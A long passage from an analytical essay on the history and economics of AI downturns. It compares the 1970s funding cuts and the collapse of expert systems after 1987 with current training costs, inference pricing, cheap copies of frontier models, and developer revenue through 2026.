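Writers who describe a first AI winter, usually from 1974 to 1980, infer a general collapse from Lighthill's report and DARPA's new demands. Haigh doubts it happened. He does not see how an attack on one controversial British laboratory could have caused an international loss of funding, and he suspects that online summaries have spread the idea more than historians have. Galanos (2023), who connects the history of AI with that of the internet, also wants to stop dividing AI's history into summers and winters.

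Haigh's best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, during what should have been the worst of the winter, it had 3,500, which is growth of about 23% a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing can't account for SIGART's growth. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and American researchers founded a national AI association in 1979.

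Haigh's count of mentions in English texts supports the same conclusion. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common throughout the 1970s, after its growth had stalled in the mid-1960s, a period people usually remember as a golden age.

These figures count people and mentions, so they don't measure funding. Joining an interest group takes little effort, and a growing number of researchers could have been sharing a shrinking budget. Haigh accepts that the best-known laboratories may have suffered. He thinks their losses dominate the record because their staff and graduates later wrote the memoirs and gave the speeches, even though AI was spreading at the time to many universities that had never had an ARPA contract.

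By Haigh's figures, American interest in AI grew throughout the 1970s, so the period does not count as an AI winter in the United States, despite DARPA's poor treatment of MIT. Britain comes closer, given the decade of lost confidence there. American machine translation is the clearest case, since it lost its funding and respectable researchers avoided it, but it was only one branch of AI. Haigh uses the term "AI winter" only for the slump that began in the late 1980s.

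### Cost, promises and politics

Broken promises best explain what happened to machine translation, and they gave the British council good arguments for cutting AI funding. They explain less about the AI cuts in the United States. Mansfield's amendment applied to all research funded by the Department of Defense, whether or not it had met expectations, and the Harpy project lost its funding even though it delivered what had been promised.

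In every case, researchers had few other sources of funding. Haigh gives three reasons AI was so exposed to government agencies' decisions: a few laboratories did most of the research, they needed large and expensive computers, and their products had little commercial appeal. He thinks the last was probably the most important. A translation program that people wanted to buy could have survived ALPAC, and speech recognition with paying customers would not have needed DARPA's approval.

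The rising cost of progress explains very little of the cuts. No agency faced costs that multiplied every year, and the $20 million that ALPAC counted was spread over a decade. Edinburgh's computer would have been a large purchase for the Science Research Council, but Lighthill objected to the research it was for.

The combinatorial explosion comes closest to today's argument about AI's costs, because each further step multiplies the computation required. But funders in the 1970s cut funding because they concluded that the methods were wrong, not because the costs had become unbearable. A much larger budget would have done little to change that view on the problems Lighthill had in mind. In the ten-action example, spending 100 times as much on computing extends the plan from twelve steps to fourteen.

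## Why the commercial AI boom of the 1980s collapsed

By 1980, some AI researchers had found a way around the combinatorial explosion by giving a program so much knowledge of one narrow job that it hardly needed to search. Lighthill had complained that programs worked only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the particular problem, but a new industry now sold such programs. Its main product was the expert system, which applies rules taken from human specialists.

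Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems, and on computers to run them, until about 1987. Then many of them lost interest, and this time even Haigh agrees that an AI winter followed. That winter is the closest precedent for one today, because AI already had paying customers when the winter began.

### XCON

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) let customers choose the parts of their computers, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors checked the orders by hand, which delayed production, and many attempts to automate their work had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote an expert system for the job, which he called R1 and DEC called XCON.

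Each rule has the form "if these conditions hold, do this". For example, if a cabinet contains a module but no power supply, and has room for one, the program should add a power supply of the right voltage to the order. The program compares its rules with the current details of the order, applies one that fits, updates the order and repeats the process. A typical computer had about 90 components, but McDermott (1981) explained in *R1* that the program needed little search because its rules were enough to determine what to do at each step. In the earlier example of a robot with ten possible actions, this is like ruling out nine of them every time, which leaves one twelve-step plan to consider instead of a trillion.

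By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported savings of $25 million a year. Another common estimate is $40 million over six years. The two figures are compatible only if most of the savings came late in that period.

XCON was also a lot of work to maintain, because its rules had to change whenever DEC's products did. It had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980. Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, says DEC's engineers needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it later grew to 2,500. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC began to train new maintainers for about a year, with 14 weeks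 of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had reached 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day. The yearly total, about 3,100, was more than the whole system had contained a few years before.

A large set of rules is also harder to change safely, because a new rule can interfere with any of the old ones. When the number of rules grew eightfold, from 750 to 6,200, the number of pairs that might clash grew 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs never clash, so these figures exaggerate the extra work. DEC responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, which its developers hoped would make changes easier.

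### Three governments and a billion dollars

XCON helped persuade other companies that AI could be profitable. By 1985, corporations were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, most of it on their own AI departments. *21st-Century AI* (Menzies, 2003) describes soaring attendance at AI conferences and a huge boom in North American start-ups, and compares the unrealistic expectations to those of the dot-com years.

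Governments also funded AI, partly for fear of falling behind one another. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced its Fifth Generation project in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

| Programme | Start | Budget | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982 | $850 million announced, roughly $400 million spent | Computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason |
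| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983 | About $1 billion over ten years | Machine intelligence, with a self-driving vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a battle-management system as test cases |
| Alvey (Britain) | 1983 | £350 million, of which industry paid about £150 million | Better chips, software engineering and user interfaces, and "intelligent knowledge-based systems" |

These budgets overstate what AI received, since all three programmes also paid for other computing research. The American programme, run by DARPA, was the most ambitious. *Strategic Computing* (2002), by the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, describes its goal as a machine that would run ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". The programme's managers planned to develop the chips, the computers and the AI software separately and then combine them, much as the Apollo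 programme had combined the parts of a Moon mission.

### The warning of 1984

At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed whether the AI boom would end badly. Drew McDermott of Yale chaired it, and the other speakers were Roger Schank, XCON's creator John McDermott, the journalist Mitchell Waldrop, Ron Ohlander of DARPA and the computer scientist B. Chandrasekaran. Later accounts often credit the panel's warning to Schank and Marvin Minsky, but in the transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Minsky comes up only in someone else's anecdote.

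Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse because its vehicles didn't work, the Fifth Generation and every start-up would fail, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody could get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would rename their projects. He said some people already called this an "AI Winter", but he didn't think it was likely.

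Schank was more worried, mainly about large companies. Many of them had set up AI groups whose members had read only a book or two on the subject. He expected that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, who could then cut research funding. He called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant", although in popular retellings the panel predicts a chain reaction that spreads through it.

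John McDermott doubted that disappointment would drive funders away. He thought customers might expect too much of AI systems, underestimate the training needed to build one, assume that every project would succeed, or believe that a finished system never made errors. He argued that they would learn from these mistakes and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of the systems were useful.

A member of the audience asked McDermott for successful systems other than R1 (also called XCON), which was "fast becoming ancient history". He named several, including one that gave advice on drilling, but admitted he didn't know how much companies used them or what they saved. He could say with more confidence that DEC had four or five more in use. Four years after XCON's delivery, the boom still depended heavily on that one system at DEC.

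Chandrasekaran criticised the belief, familiar today, that improving a working system would take only more of the same, such as 30,000 rules or a faster computer. He thought researchers lacked good theories of how to use knowledge, and that more rules wouldn't make up for this. He expected an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would shrink rather than burst.

Ohlander was the most confident. He expected failures but thought a few important successes would keep interest alive and government funding would probably increase. Someone asked whether DARPA might drop AI again, as it had dropped speech understanding in the 1970s. Ohlander, who hadn't been there at the time, believed the agency had sacrificed that programme to newer projects, and he put the chances of a repeat at "nil".

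### Cheaper computers

The first big failure was in hardware. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language that ran slowly on ordinary computers because a Lisp program has to check what kind of data it is handling and reuse memory it no longer needs, all while it runs. Companies such as Symbolics, founded by people from MIT's AI laboratory, built computers with special circuits for these tasks.

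In the mid-1980s, a Symbolics Lisp machine commonly cost between $50,000 and well over $100,000, depending on its memory and disks, while a general-purpose workstation from Sun Microsystems could cost $10,000–30,000. At first the Lisp machine's speed could justify the difference. Then ordinary chips got faster, and companies such as Lucid and Franz wrote versions of Lisp that ran well on them.

Symbolics sold too few machines to keep up easily. Suppose, for illustration, that designing a new processor costs $20 million. A company that sells 2,000 computers has to add $10,000 to the price of each one to recover that cost, while a maker of general-purpose computers that sells 200,000 has to add only $100. The larger company can therefore afford new designs more often, and each new design makes Symbolics's special circuits less worthwhile.

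The market for Lisp machines, worth about half a billion dollars a year, collapsed in 1987. Symbolics, whose sales had peaked at a little over $100 million a year around 1986, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. Texas Instruments and Xerox stopped making Lisp machines.

None of this made AI more expensive, because a laboratory that replaced a Lisp machine with a Sun workstation could run much the same programs for less. Those who had built or financed the expensive version lost out, and they were some of the most visible companies in AI. The closest equivalent today would be a cheap AI model that does most of what an expensive one does. Such a model could ruin the developer of the expensive one, which is the danger Martens saw in free-riding, but leave customers better off.

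### Expert systems in daily use

By the early 1990s companies were abandoning many of their expert systems too, even though the systems could now run on cheaper computers that companies already owned. NASA, for example, had developed a rule-based tool, CLIPS, that worked on ordinary computers.

The boom collapsed partly because expert systems failed badly outside their narrow domains. Douglas Lenat, who worked on giving computers common sense, liked to imagine entering a description of a rusty old car into a program for diagnosing skin diseases. The program might well conclude that the car had measles. A human specialist would notice at once that something was wrong, but the program would just apply its rules, which didn't include the fact that cars don't catch diseases. No list of such exceptions can ever be complete, a difficulty researchers call the qualification problem.

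The systems also didn't learn from experience, so people had to enter every change, and the specialists who supplied the rules had other work to do. DEC could justify a team of trained maintainers because it configured tens of thousands of orders, but a company that needed similar advice a few times a week couldn't justify one.

The best evidence suggests that technical failure was only part of the reason for the collapse. In *Early Expert Systems: Where Are They Now?* (1995), the management researcher Grandon Gill surveyed the fate of the first wave of commercial systems. Most had fallen into disuse between 1987 and 1992, and only about a third were still thriving. Gill found that this was usually because users hadn't accepted a system, its developers had left, nobody had arranged for its maintenance, or the company had changed its priorities, rather than because of technical or economic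 failure.

John McDermott was therefore partly right in 1984. Many customers were not angry about the expert systems they had bought, but they stopped using them and so did not order more.

### DARPA and the Fifth Generation

In 1987 the mathematician Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office that ran Strategic Computing. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming". He wanted to spend the agency's money on technologies that were about to take off, and he didn't think AI was one of them. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that he cut AI's funding "deeply and brutally". Ohlander had thought AI was safe because the head of the agency supported it, but that support ended when the people in charge changed.

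The programme continued until 1993. According to Roland and Shiman, it shifted its money and attention from AI towards high-performance computing, and never combined its separate technologies into the single intelligent machine it had planned. The vehicle could follow a road on a test site, but the Army didn't get one it could use.

Another Strategic Computing project succeeded, but too late to prevent the cuts. DART, a logistics planning program, helped the US military move troops and supplies during the Gulf War of 1991. According to one widely repeated estimate, by 1995 it had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in 30 years.

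Japan ended the Fifth Generation project in 1992. Its engineers had built working parallel computers for programs written as logical statements, but the project didn't produce machines that could converse or reason like people. Meanwhile, ordinary processors had improved so quickly that there was little reason to want the project's special hardware, which was the same problem Symbolics had. Britain's Alvey programme didn't get a second phase on the same scale.

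### Hendler's explanation

In *Avoiding Another AI Winter* (2008), the computer scientist James Hendler thought the usual account of the collapse gave too much weight to the faults of expert systems. He saw several causes acting together, including cuts in public research in the 1970s. New products depend on research done long before, so these cuts left companies in the 1980s with fewer ideas to use. Expert systems needed better ways to learn and to handle unfamiliar cases, and those methods weren't ready when customers began to complain.

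This would explain why companies could keep adding rules to XCON but couldn't solve the underlying problem. Hendler's account also implies that a funding cut can cause the most damage a decade later, when people have forgotten it.

The evidence for the delayed effect is thin, however. Haigh's membership figures show American AI growing quickly in the 1970s, when it should have been running short of people and ideas. Schank also gave a different reason for the shortage in 1984. He reported a DARPA official's complaint that the agency had more money than it could find researchers to spend it on. Start-ups and large companies were hiring people away from universities, so the boom itself may have held back the research it needed. Both explanations could be true, but Hendler's implies that public research funding is the best protection today, while Schank's implies that a boom can weaken research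 even when funding is at its highest.

Hendler wrote because he feared another AI winter was coming, as funders were again moving from basic research to applications. Instead, the deep learning boom began about four years later.

### The 1990s and the recovery

Researchers continued their AI work under other names throughout the winter, partly because the term "artificial intelligence" discouraged funders. A man from a Fortune 50 company told the 1984 panel that his group was already trying to drop the term.

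Increasingly, researchers also had programs find patterns in data instead of asking specialists for rules. In speech recognition, which DARPA had started to fund again under Strategic Computing, statistical methods gradually replaced handwritten rules. By 2001 speech recognition was a market worth about $4 billion a year. Banks used neural networks to detect credit card fraud and read cheques, and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

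These successes did little for AI's reputation, because people tended to stop calling a program AI once it worked. This makes the end of the winter hard to date. Interest in the name stayed low long after useful work had resumed, so someone counting products would date the end much earlier than Haigh, who counts mentions of the name.

The full recovery came after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest with about half the errors of its nearest rival. Its central ideas were decades old, but researchers now had more training data and cheaper computation, much of it on graphics chips designed for video games. Mass-market hardware sales, which had helped destroy the Lisp machine, now benefited AI by funding the development of chips that AI researchers could never have afforded to develop.

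### The two downturns compared

| | Cuts of 1966–1974 | Collapse after 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Who funded AI | A few American agencies, and one research council in Britain | Corporations, investors in start-ups, and the American, Japanese and British governments |
| What researchers or sellers promised | High-quality translation, and machines that could see, talk and solve general problems | Specialists' judgement in software, self-driving military vehicles, and computers that converse and reason |
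| Trigger | Critical reviews, and Congress's restriction on military research | Cheaper workstations, disappointing expert systems, and a new official at DARPA |
| Role of cost | Machine translation cost more than the cheapest human translators; cost mattered little elsewhere | A cheaper substitute undercut Lisp machines, and expert systems were costly to maintain |
| Depth and length | About 20 years for American machine translation and almost ten for British AI; American AI as a whole kept gaining members | Most Lisp companies failed by the early 1990s; estimates of the winter's length run from six years to two decades |
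| What ended it | Commercial expert systems, and rivalry with Japan | Statistical methods, more data and cheaper computation |

In both periods, funders decided that a particular approach wouldn't deliver what they wanted soon enough. The damage was worst where one buyer or agency supplied most of the money, as in machine translation and British AI. The second collapse happened despite a wider range of funders, because many of them had backed the same products and were disappointed at about the same time. In both cases AI recovered with the help of a different approach, and more money for the old one probably wouldn't have sped up the recovery much.

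The table is much less useful for estimating how likely another winter is. Two winters in the 70 years since the field got its name in 1956 would be one every 35 years. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that a winter starts in the next t years is

1 − e^(−2t/70),

which is about 13% for five years. If Haigh is right that only the second was a real winter, the figure falls to about 7%. But two events say little about the true rate. A standard 95% interval runs from one winter every 10 years to one every 290, so the five-year probability could be anywhere from 2% to 40%. The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful as well, since a winter presumably needs a boom before it.

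Neither downturn followed an exponential rise in the cost of developing AI. XCON came closest, because each addition became harder as the number of rules grew, but DEC kept paying, and the funders who left had other reasons. High running costs made products easy to undercut or abandon, but no developer in either period had to spend several times as much on each new advance. The cost-explosion path therefore has no precedent in the history of AI. This is only mildly reassuring, because progress didn't depend on multiplying spending then, so funding couldn't have collapsed in that way.

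## Whether each step of progress costs more than the last

For about a decade, developers have multiplied their spending on training from one leading model to the next, which nobody did in the earlier AI booms. Meanwhile, matching an existing model gets cheaper every year. People may disagree about whether AI progress is becoming more expensive because some are thinking of the cost of building the best model and others of the cost of catching up with last year's.

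### The scaling law

The best-known formula for the idea that the frontier needs multiplying budgets comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained language models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on texts of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

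Each model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, was measured. If a model gave the actual next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. An average loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2.7 to nearly 7%.

When they split the compute C in the best way between a larger model and more data, the loss L followed

L = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. The pattern held while compute grew by eight orders of magnitude. To cut the loss by 10%, a developer has to multiply its compute by

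0.9^(−1/0.05) = 0.9^(−20) ≈ 8.2.

Cutting the loss by 10% takes 8.2 times as much compute, and cutting it by another 10% takes 68 times the original amount. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. The argument that AI's costs will explode starts from this kind of arithmetic.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most extra compute on model size, so a developer with ten times the compute would build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training data should grow about equally. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and more than four times as much training text. It performed better with about the same compute, but developers could gain from this rebalancing only once.

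The formula above also implies that enough compute would bring the loss as close to zero as anyone liked. Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't be right, because text is partly unpredictable. The later version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, has a floor L∞ that no amount of compute can get below:

L = L∞ + A × C^(−α).

If the floor is 1.7 and α is 0.15 (round numbers, for illustration), cutting the loss by 10% from 3.0 to 2.7 takes about six times as much compute, while a 10% cut from 2.0 to 1.8 takes about 1,500 times as much. The exponent varies between kinds of experiment, so the formula describes the data only locally and is unreliable far outside the tested range.

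Neither version of the formula measures the value of a lower loss. Customers pay for what a model can do, and a model that predicts text slightly better may be able to do things its predecessor couldn't. The formula also covers only pre-training, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from other methods.

### What developers pay for the frontier

The cost of a training run depends a good deal on how it is calculated. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models released up to 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at the time. For each model, they counted electricity and the value that the chips and other hardware lost during the final training run. On this basis, the cost rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Martens extended this rate to 2030.

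GPT-4's final training run works out to $40 million, but the hardware for it cost about $800 million to buy. Someone has to raise that $800 million before training starts, even if the chips can later train other models.

The $40 million also leaves out staff and experiments. Cottier and colleagues added both for four models, including GPT-4, and found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total and electricity for only 2–6%. They assumed that the whole project took between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run. (Such choices probably explain why they put Gemini Ultra's final run at $30 million, while Martens used $120 million for the same model.)

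If the trend continued, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Outsiders can't check whether the trend has continued, because no reliable public figures exist for the compute used to train the leading closed models of 2026. The nearest substitute is each company's total spending on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its research, Anthropic's spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

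The record score on Epoch's capabilities index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 14 points have come with a three- or fourfold increase in the two companies' compute spending. In the invented example of index points and dollars, a fourfold increase bought ten points, so the real return on spending looks a little better. It may be better still, since these totals include the computing that serves paying customers. But nothing in them suggests that advancing the frontier has become cheaper.

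### Paying more for each answer

Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) and on longer answers, neither of which Kaplan's formula included. In RL, a model attempts many problems, and the training program strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models learn this way and then give longer answers, which take much more computation. A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for the longer answers each time somebody asks a question.

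The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), worries that rising spending is behind much of the growth in METR's time horizons. METR tries to measure the best a model can do, so it lets the model keep working until more computation no longer helps. Ord divided the cost of attempting a task by the number of hours a human would need for it, which gives an hourly rate that can be compared with an engineer's wage.

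He took his figures from a METR chart of horizon against cost. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. The longer task was less than three times as long but cost nearly 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or about $525 an attempt, and half of those attempts failed. The human engineers on the chart cost $120 an hour.

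Each model also had a point where its hourly cost was lowest, which Ord calls its sweet spot. That cost was 40 cents for Grok 4 and $40 for o3. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour, even at their sweet spots. Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend would increasingly show what is possible rather than what is affordable.

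He acknowledges that his evidence is thin. The chart covered few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models were METR's estimates. He has shown a link between long horizons and high costs, but he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, which he would need to do to show that it has risen over time.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, which gives two reasons why running AI models may cost more over time. Models may use more computation on the same task, which is inference scaling, or they may take on larger tasks, which also cost more when people do them. Only the first makes AI more expensive relative to human labour. In a later reply to concerns about cost, Redwood Research looks at tasks at each leading model's 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It finds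 that the models complete these tasks for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as models have improved.

The 3% figure covers only successful attempts. If failures cost as much as successes, a customer who paid for both would pay about 6%, still far below o3's $350 an hour. Much of the gap probably arises because the two estimates describe different points on the curve. Ord's highest figures describe a model near its limit, where a lot of extra computation achieves almost nothing. An average successful run stops well before that and is closer to what a customer would buy. Redwood's result is therefore the better guide to whether AI can compete with human labour today, though it doesn't show that the next increase in capability will be cheap.

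Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes and disputes a separate argument by Ord about RL. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times as much computation to answer raised the model's score on a competition mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half the first, so matching the first would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much RL training.

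Epoch objects that the charts have few data points and no numbers on their horizontal axes. It also cites a smaller experiment in which a better RL method had more than twice the slope of an ordinary one. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure of 10,000 to 100, so the figure is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Epoch accepts his more basic point that RL helps largely by letting models make good use of longer answers.

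Test scores reflect this extra spending too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined historical prices with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. The cost of running the leading models rose between threefold and 18-fold a year. In an extreme case on another benchmark, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, scores at a fixed cost improved about half as fast as scores overall, so some of the steady progress came from developers spending more per question. The gap was much smaller on the paper's mathematics and software benchmarks.

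### The price of matching an existing model

Epoch's main answer to Ord is that he looked only at models that were the best available at release. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do as well. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year.

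Epoch estimates that the cost of getting AI to do a given task generally falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. At the slower rate, it would cost $2,000 after two years. Epoch doubts that the trend can continue indefinitely, because very small models may lack the capacity for general work. The measured fall may also be too large, because some small models are distilled, meaning they are trained to imitate larger ones, and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in use.

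Gundlach and colleagues independently found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI's earlier study found that prices per token fell between nine- and 900-fold. Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch have since estimated that the cost of completing a task fell 13-fold.

The lowest estimate comes from Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*. He collected 21,024 list prices and estimated each model's capability from its benchmark scores, much as Epoch does for its index. He then fitted

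log(price) = a + b × capability + (month effect),

so that the month effects show how the price of a fixed capability changed. It fell by about 40% a year per token, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. For the price per completed task, Zhu couldn't establish any fall at all.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model that reaches a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
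| Epoch AI (Emberson and Roodman) | A completed task, at the lowest cost | Since 2023 | About 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, across all models on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | A completed task at a given capability | Months up to July 2026 | Not established |

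Much of the disagreement comes from which models each study follows. Zhu averages over all models on sale, while the others follow the cheapest models that are good enough. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves much more than the market average suggests. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because even the lowest per-token prices in Zhu's data fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year.

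The measured fall in price also depends on how capable the models are. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year among models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, but 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. The studies also cover different periods. All of the fall in Zhu's index came in 2025, and the index then stayed roughly flat from January to July 2026. The data in Epoch's earlier study and in Gundlach and colleagues' study end before that flat period.

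Zhu's result for completed tasks is weaker than it seems. He calculated the price of a task by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens a model needs, but he had token counts from only July or August 2026 and applied them to earlier months. He therefore couldn't have detected a model using fewer tokens for the same task over time. His data also included only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, and he says he couldn't test their 13-fold fall.

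Prices can fall without better methods, because chips improve and competition cuts sellers' profit margins. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so anyone can run them. Hosts of the same open model compete mostly on price, so their profit margins should already be thin. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold gain per year to algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the figure as 3.2, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8.

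Estimates for training are similar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019. That is a 43-fold efficiency gain in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with an interval of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months is equivalent to a 2.8-fold gain a year.

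Threefold a year is a reasonable central guess, but the range around it is wide. Matching today's best model two years from now would take 44% of the compute at 1.5-fold a year, but only about 2% at 6.8-fold.

Developers also achieved part of the large fall in prices by spending more on training. They can train a small model for much longer than usual, or distil it from a large one, to make it cheap to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that each tenfold saving in running costs takes ten to 100 times as much training compute.

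### Who benefits from cheap copies

If a price falls to a fifth, sales have to rise more than fivefold for the developer's revenue to grow. Sales apparently have risen that much so far. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that usage was growing faster than computing costs were falling, so total spending kept rising. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. According to IMD, a Swiss business school, 5,000 Uber engineers took up a coding tool at $500–2,000 each per month, and the company used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months.

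OpenAI's revenue has grown roughly as fast as its spending on compute. Its revenue run rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), while its compute spending was also growing about threefold a year. But investors also worry about cheaper tokens, which Fortune called *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* in a September headline (Roytburg, 2026).

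The worry makes sense if rivals do the copying. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, and it matches the scores the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Open models that run on consumer hardware trail the frontier by a year or less. By November 2025, most of the models with the best value for money at low and middling scores on GPQA Diamond were open, though closed models still had the highest scores.

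A short lag makes development costs harder to recover when each frontier model costs more than the last. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and customers stop paying extra for it once an open model catches up. If that takes a year, the developer has to earn $500 million a month on top of its running costs to recover the $6 billion. If it takes six months, the developer has to earn $1 billion a month. If the next model costs 2.4 times as much and the lag is still six months, that rises to $2.4 billion a month.

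In practice, customers seem slower to leave than this. China's six leading AI companies, some of which publish open models, earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This comparison understates the pressure from open models, because other companies can host them and the threat of switching may keep a closed developer's prices down. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell slightly faster among closed models than among open ones, and they attributed part of that to competition, though they thought better methods mattered more.

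Zhu's data also show that the cheap copy often comes from the company that made the original. His index fell furthest in September 2025, and OpenAI's own GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini accounted for about 43% and 21% of that fall. An outside company contributed more in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 accounted for about a third of the fall. The listed prices of existing models barely moved in either month. A developer that sells the cheap version itself can keep its existing customers and serve more with the same chips.

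Up to the summer of 2026, cheaper reproduction probably did more to widen the market than to ruin the leading companies. This is uncertain because a developer's revenue may be rising from new customers while each model still fails to pay for itself. A year of slower growth would expose those losses.

Settling the question would require accounts for individual models, showing what each cost to develop and how much it earned each month after running costs, before and after a rival matched it for less. If a model usually recovers its development cost before a rival matches it, or keeps earning afterwards, developers can withstand fast copying. If earnings collapse before the model has recovered its development cost, each new model needs fresh money from investors, as the cost-explosion path requires.

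Developers don't publish such accounts. Usage figures from a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models, could show whether a closed model loses users when an open one catches up. But they would cover only the marketplace's customers, who probably find it easiest to switch.

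## Whether revenue and borrowing can carry the spending

Anthropic doesn't publish accounts for individual models either, but it had to publish accounts for the whole company before it could sell shares to the public in November 2026. By the middle of that year, it had almost stopped losing money on its operations. The big technology companies that supply its computing power are making record profits, but three of the four largest no longer bring in enough cash to pay for what they are building, so they have started to borrow heavily.

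### The spending beside the revenue

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. By late October 2026, they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year. This was slightly less than they had forecast in July, because Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft made the cut because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, which doesn't suggest weak demand.

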